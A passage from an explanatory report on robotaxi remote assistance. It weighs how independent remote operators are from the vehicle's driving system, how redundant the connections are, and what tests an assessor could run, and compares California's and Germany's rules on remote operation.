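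Roadside cameras are more independent than the car's own cameras because they share neither the car's position nor its modem. They could show an operator what is behind a bus. But they cover few streets, and cities or private owners control most of them. A power cut can also disable them along with the traffic lights, and residents may object to a taxi company watching their street. For school buses, a radio signal sent when the stop arms are out would be simpler than video and would not depend on a clear view of the bus.

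The operator could also use the cameras of another robotaxi nearby. If 900 robotaxis were driving in San Francisco, scattered at random over its 47 square miles, the nearest one would be about 180 metres away on average, and often around a corner. The method would therefore work best in a traffic jam, when many cars are close together. The second car runs the same software and may make the same mistake, so the operator should see its video and not just its list of detected objects.

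### An answer the ADS has not influenced

To give an independent opinion, an operator should see the plain video before any boxes or drawings. The workstation can add these labels once the operator has answered, and the car can stay where it is if the labels conflict with the answer. This adds a few seconds to each request. Withholding the labels may be a bigger drawback in fog, because labels helped people decide safely in the German Aerospace Center's experiments. An operator who can't see the road without the labels should be able to say so.

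The question should be neutral too, like the three-way choice about a school bus's stop arms.

A second reviewer would catch some of the first one's mistakes, but fewer if the same blurred picture can mislead both. If each gives a wrong answer 1% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong only 0.01% of the time, which makes undetected errors a hundred times rarer. If 30% of the mistakes have a shared cause, the beta-factor model used earlier for mobile connections gives a rate of about 0.3%, which makes them only about three times rarer.

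A second reviewer would help more if the two saw different evidence, such as views from two cameras or images taken a few seconds apart, and neither should see the other's answer before giving their own. Using two reviewers doubles the work per question, which can create a queue in an emergency, so a company could reserve them for the few questions where a wrong answer might kill someone, such as whether to pass a school bus or move after a collision.

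Software would be a cheaper second reviewer but probably a less independent one, because a model trained on the same fleet's recordings could have the same gaps as the ADS. Koopman expects cost pressure to lead some company to use a chatbot for remote assistance. He also imagines an operator whose screen shows a countdown to a reprimand for slowness while a chatbot reports that everything is fine. The operator's review would add very little under those conditions.

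None of this helps if the ADS never sends a request. The car also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the ADS's interpretation of the scene, like the mismatch in wheel speeds that finally stopped the Cruise car. Simple checks of this kind could also call an operator and hold the car still, but they produce false alarms, and each one takes up an operator's time.

Having staff watch random clips from cars that didn't ask for help would be a poor way to find rare mistakes. One ten-second clip for every thousand miles that Waymo's fleet drives would make about 4,000 clips a week, which one person could watch in about 11 hours. At 20 mph, those clips would cover only about 220 miles of driving, so a mistake that happens once in 100,000 miles would almost never appear. Staff would learn more from clips of places where the robotaxi did something that other drivers did not.

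### A connection with fewer shared parts

Two mobile carriers help most when they use different masts, fibre routes and power supplies. In the earlier example, where one failure in ten had a shared cause, the car was unreachable about 0.11% of the time. If only one failure in fifty has a shared cause, the figure falls to about 0.03%. It is hard to find out what the carriers share, since they may not disclose their cable routes. A robotaxi company would have to require this information in its contracts and check it during real outages.

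A satellite link avoids the local masts, cables and power supply. Satellites in low orbit add tens of milliseconds of delay, which is fine for advice. A geostationary satellite adds at least 240 milliseconds in each direction, which is too slow for remote driving in traffic but tolerable for a question about a stationary car. Smith wrote after the San Francisco blackout that he had not asked Waymo whether it had several cellular networks or any alternative to cellular service.

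Tall buildings, tunnels and car parks block satellite signals, and after an earthquake many other people will want the same capacity. But the backup doesn't have to carry full video. At 100 kilobits per second, a compressed still picture of 100 kilobytes arrives in eight seconds, and an instruction to leave the road takes far less time.

To guard against a server failure, the company needs a second set of servers in another place, and it should not install the same update on both at once. A simpler protection is to give the car a list of safe places to stop, and permission to use them, in advance, so that it doesn't have to reach anybody when the connection fails.

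The company can also avoid streets with poor coverage. Its cars can measure delay and dropouts on every trip, and the route planner can rule out places where the connection often fails. Passengers would face detours and lose service in some areas. Measurements from an ordinary day are also a poor guide to coverage during a festival or a blackout.

Germany's rules on remote driving have the same weakness. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) allows a remotely driven vehicle to operate only in an area that the authorities have approved as suitable. In their assessment, the authorities disregard defects that would appear only under force majeure or exceptional circumstances. This makes approval practical, since no street is suitable in every disaster, but it leaves out many of the events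 most likely to disrupt the vehicle's surroundings and its connection at the same time.

### Keeping a whole fleet out of trouble

Suspending service helps most while the connection and the traffic lights still work, because the cars then face fewer problems on the way home. Suspension loses the company fares and may leave passengers without a ride, so managers will be tempted to wait. It helps to set the trigger beforehand, such as a power cut above a certain size or a wait of more than 30 seconds for an operator.

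Spare operators are a more expensive protection. Keeping the 16 extra agents from the hypothetical blackout example on duty around the clock would require 2,688 paid hours a week, and the agents would be idle for nearly all of that time. Calling in trained managers would be cheaper but slower. Spare staff in the same building would share its power and internet connection, so at least some of them should work elsewhere.

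Smith has also observed inadequate systems across the industry for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests, and warns that they can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain. Better software costs much less than hiring, but it depends on a current map of the fleet, which the company may lose along with the server.

A recovery crew on the street is the most independent backup because its members can see the scene without video. They still need a way to move the car that works without the company's servers, such as a physical key or a local override. Distance is the main limit. If each job takes 45 minutes including travel, six crews would need almost eight hours for the 62 retrievals that Waymo made in the blackout. Crews on bicycles or motorcycles could get through a jam more easily, but they couldn't bring a tow truck.

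### Better stops or a better link?

Improving the vehicle's own ability to stop safely protects against a failed link, a long queue and a confused operator, while a better link protects against only the first. Suppose, for example, that cars stop for help 10,000 times, and one stop in five is in a live lane. An operator normally answers within ten seconds, but a car whose link has failed waits 15 minutes.

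| | Link down at 0.1% of stops | Link down at 5% of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Total time spent standing in live lanes | About 360 minutes | About 1,820 minutes |
| Saved by halving the stops in live lanes | About 180 minutes | About 910 minutes |
| Saved by halving the link failures | About 15 minutes | About 740 minutes |

The second column may be more accurate for crowded or damaged streets, where hard driving problems and poor connections occur together. Halving the number of bad stops still saves more there, because it halves the whole total, while a better link reduces only one part of it. But the comparison leaves out cost. If a company can halve link failures cheaply but would need years of engineering to halve bad stops, it should fix the link first.

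Some of the engineering changes are fairly modest. The ADS can request help before the car enters a junction, and wait to enter until there is room on the other side. It can also record the last safe place it passed and, where the law and the traffic allow, reverse a few metres. The minimum standard that Smith wants for the minimal risk condition would require improvements like these.

More caution can also do harm, because a car that brakes for every possible hazard will surprise the driver behind it. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The figure doesn't show how many of those collisions followed an unnecessary stop.

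Remote operators are needed because some vehicles cannot free themselves. A car may find no legal path around a fallen tree, or a police officer may want it to drive over a kerb. Its ADS may also develop a fault after the car has stopped across two lanes. Tesla's argument for remote driving applies in this last case, because better planning software can't help a car whose planning software has failed.

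Remote driving needs working cameras, brakes, steering and communications, so it is useful when the ADS fails but in little else. When a flood or a power failure has disabled the car itself, only someone on the street can help. It would therefore make sense to spend first on better stops and local crews, and then on a second connection for the cars that remain stuck.

### Five tests for an assessor

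Companies mostly describe their safeguards in words. An assessor could test them by deliberately causing the faults, on a closed track or in a simulation that uses the real operators and workstations. The operators should not know when a test is coming.

| Test | How to run it | Result that counts as independence |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link during a request | Disconnect the car while it waits in a lane, in a junction, and after hitting a dummy | The car leaves traffic unaided, or a crew clears it within a set time. After the collision it stays still |
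| Freeze the video | Repeat the last frame while the heartbeat messages continue | The workstation blocks the answer, or the car rejects it because the picture is too old |
| Cover a camera | Put mud on the lens that shows the hazard | The operator gets the missing view from another source, or reports that it is missing, and the car waits |
| Give a wrong answer | Have an operator call a red light green, or say that a loading school bus is inactive | The car waits, whether or not there is a solid object in its path |
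| Fail many vehicles together | Disconnect a server, then send hundreds of simulated requests to the staff on duty | Emergency routes stay open, and waits stay below a limit set beforehand |

The first test measures whether something else, on the car or nearby, takes over when the remote operator has no connection and so can't help. A company could pass without a satellite link if its cars always reached a kerb.

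To test whether operators interpret scenes independently of the ADS, an assessor can compare how often they are right about scenes the ADS classified correctly with how often they are right about scenes it got wrong. If operators are right 98% of the time in both groups, their mistakes have little to do with the ADS's. If they are right about 98% of the first group but only 70% of the second, they tend to get the same scenes wrong as the ADS. Part of the gap may come from scenes that are hard for anyone, so the assessor should also show the difficult scenes, without labels and in full quality, to people who have never used the company's software. If those people do much better than the operators, the workstation is contributing to the operators' errors.

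One successful demonstration proves little. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing goes wrong in *n* trials, the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that a car accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers, an assessor therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure. The trials should include many kinds of question, because 300 wrong answers about a parked lorry would not test how the car handles wrong answers about red lights.

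An assessor cannot stage 300 real blackouts, so testing whole fleets has to combine simulations with a few live drills. The tests should include two faults at once, such as dark traffic signals and a congested network. Koopman wants regulators to go at least this far. He told Reuters, in an article that Insurance Journal carried, that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to provide "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly".

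### What California requires

California has the most detailed American rules on remote operation that bear on these faults. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised them on 28 April 2026. Some provisions applied immediately and others would follow over the next months, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

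California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* covers testing and contains most of the rules for remote staff. A remote driver needs a state permit, a licence held for three years and a nearly clean driving record. A remote assistant needs a valid licence, plus training and certification for each type of request. The DMV told the Assembly's committee that a foreign licence counts as valid, so Waymo can continue to use agents in the Philippines.

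The same document requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The company must describe what triggers a request, what the assistant sees and how that helps the assistant understand the scene. It must also give the average and maximum latency and explain how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. Several companies gave Senator Markey no worst-case figure, so requiring one is a clear advance, at least for the regulator.

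California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* applies the staff rules to commercial robotaxis. It also requires companies to certify that they monitor each driverless vehicle through a process that includes "a redundant communications network". Companies must describe what the vehicle and the staff do if the link fails or deteriorates. Another provision covers how the vehicle comes to a controlled stop after an ADS failure, including, "to the extent practicable", by moving a safe distance from the active lanes.

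These provisions address a shared fault, the loss of the link, but mostly by requiring descriptions. The requirement for a redundant network doesn't mention separate masts, cables or power supplies, so two carriers on one mast might satisfy it. A company must explain how it works out how many assistants it needs, but the rules set no minimum. The provisions on remote staff also don't require a company to say whether an assistant has a view that the ADS lacks, or whether the vehicle can detect a wrong answer.

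The rules also include the 30-second limit for answering emergency officials and require the staff who answer to know the vehicle's situation. Companies must have staff who can stop the vehicle or have it moved. When officials send a notice to keep out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Both duties depend on a working connection, so a company could send the direction on time and still have cars in the area that never received it.

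The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, as well as suspend or revoke its permit. It lacked this power in August 2023, when it had to rely on Cruise's agreement to halve its fleet. The new power could make early suspension compulsory, if the DMV uses it quickly enough.

### What the new reports leave out

California now collects monthly reports of what it calls vehicle immobilizations. The reports record how long the vehicle was stopped in the lane, how it was moved and whether it obstructed an emergency response. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news.

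The definition, however, covers only a vehicle in an active lane that cannot continue and that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for a remote assistant and then drives off by itself doesn't appear to qualify. The Assembly's paper gives the December 2025 blackout as an example of immobilization, yet nearly all of Waymo's long stops that day ended with the car driving on. But the reporting form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as a possible ending, so the DMV may read its definition more broadly.

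Another agency can still count waits of that kind. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the DMV's rules leave the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements unchanged. The commission counts a stoppage event even if the vehicle later drives on by itself.

In the immobilization report, companies also state whether several of their vehicles were stuck within 50 metres of each other. This would show a jam like the one in North Beach, but not a fleet that stopped all over a city, as Apollo Go's cars did in Wuhan, although the DMV could find that pattern by comparing the times. The form has no field for the cause or the state of the link. A separate report on system failures lists "loss of communication" as a cause, but its testing version covers cases in which a test driver took over.

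### Germany and the broader standards

Germany regulates remote driving much more tightly than California does. Its remote-driving ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. The remote driver and the workstation must be in Germany, and the driver may control only one vehicle at a time. The company must have enough qualified drivers and redundant data transmission, and it must check the cameras and sound every day before operations start.

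The ordinance also sets a limit on delay. The time from camera to screen plus the time from the controls to the vehicle may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the vehicle slows down. Above that limit, the permitted speed is:

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ total delay in seconds

The formula sets the speed limit so that the vehicle travels at most 2.78 metres during the delay, which is the distance it covers in 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h. A delay of 0.25 seconds therefore reduces the limit to 40 km/h. A four-second delay like those in Minneapolis would reduce it to 2.5 km/h, which in practice means stopping. The workstation has to display the current delay and the estimated stopping distance, and warn the driver when the delay passes the limit.

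This is better than a single cut-off because it adjusts to a connection that gets worse during the drive. The redundant transmission also partly deals with a shared fault. But a formula for delay can't correct a misleading picture, and the ordinance covers remote driving, not advice to a vehicle that drives itself. *Forschungsbedarf Teleoperation*, from Germany's federal road research institute (BASt), explains that the country introduced remote assistance separately in 2021, under its Road Traffic Act, as a task for a "technical supervisor".

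Companies that use the ordinance must also pay for an independent study of its effects on traffic safety and on the remote drivers. They must give the authorities interim findings every year and a final report 36 months after the vehicle is registered. Germany may therefore have better evidence on remote driving by the time the ordinance expires.

Two broader documents rely on a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems combines the safety case with audits, tests and monitoring of vehicles in service. Under either, protection against faults that disable the vehicle and the operator together depends on what the company argues and how hard the assessor questions that argument.

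Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in 2026 that it had found no U.S. federal standards for remote assistance. The senator's planned bill, as his office outlined it, would not address what happens when the vehicle and operator lose the same camera or mast. Cummings has come closer to addressing this by asking for a federal requirement for backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure.

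| Rule | Qualifications | Delay | Faults shared by vehicle and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's DMV rules | Yes | Companies report the average and maximum | Partly: a redundant network, and descriptions of what happens when the link fails |
| Germany's ordinance (remote driving only) | Yes, strict | 0.2 seconds, or a lower speed | Partly: redundant transmission, but approval of areas disregards exceptional events |
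| UN regulation and UL 4600 | Through the safety case | Through the safety case | Depends on the argument and the assessor |
| Senator Markey's planned bill | Yes | Yes | Not in the outline |

### What companies could disclose

Every company refused to tell the senator how often its operators intervene. The most useful disclosures would show how often the vehicle and operator fail together. A regulator could ask how many requests vehicles send per thousand miles, what share of the answers changed the vehicle's plan, and what share later proved wrong. For each long stop, it could ask whether the link was working, whether a sensor was blocked, and how long the car waited for a person. California could easily add those last three questions to its immobilization form, because the companies' logs should already contain the answers.

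Koopman wants periodic tests of operators' skills and logs of who handled each request. The logs would help investigators after a crash, but someone would have to aggregate them to find a pattern. Smith wants Waymo to respond to an incident by explaining what happened and why, acknowledging what it doesn't yet know, saying what it will do about similar risks, and later reporting when it has done it.

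The companies' objection about trade secrets is somewhat reasonable for the raw number of requests, which a competitor could use to estimate staffing costs. It is much weaker for the share of wrong answers that a vehicle accepted, or for the results of a test with a covered camera. A regulator could collect the sensitive figures in confidence and publish them as ranges. The regulator would first have to define what counts as a request to compare companies fairly.
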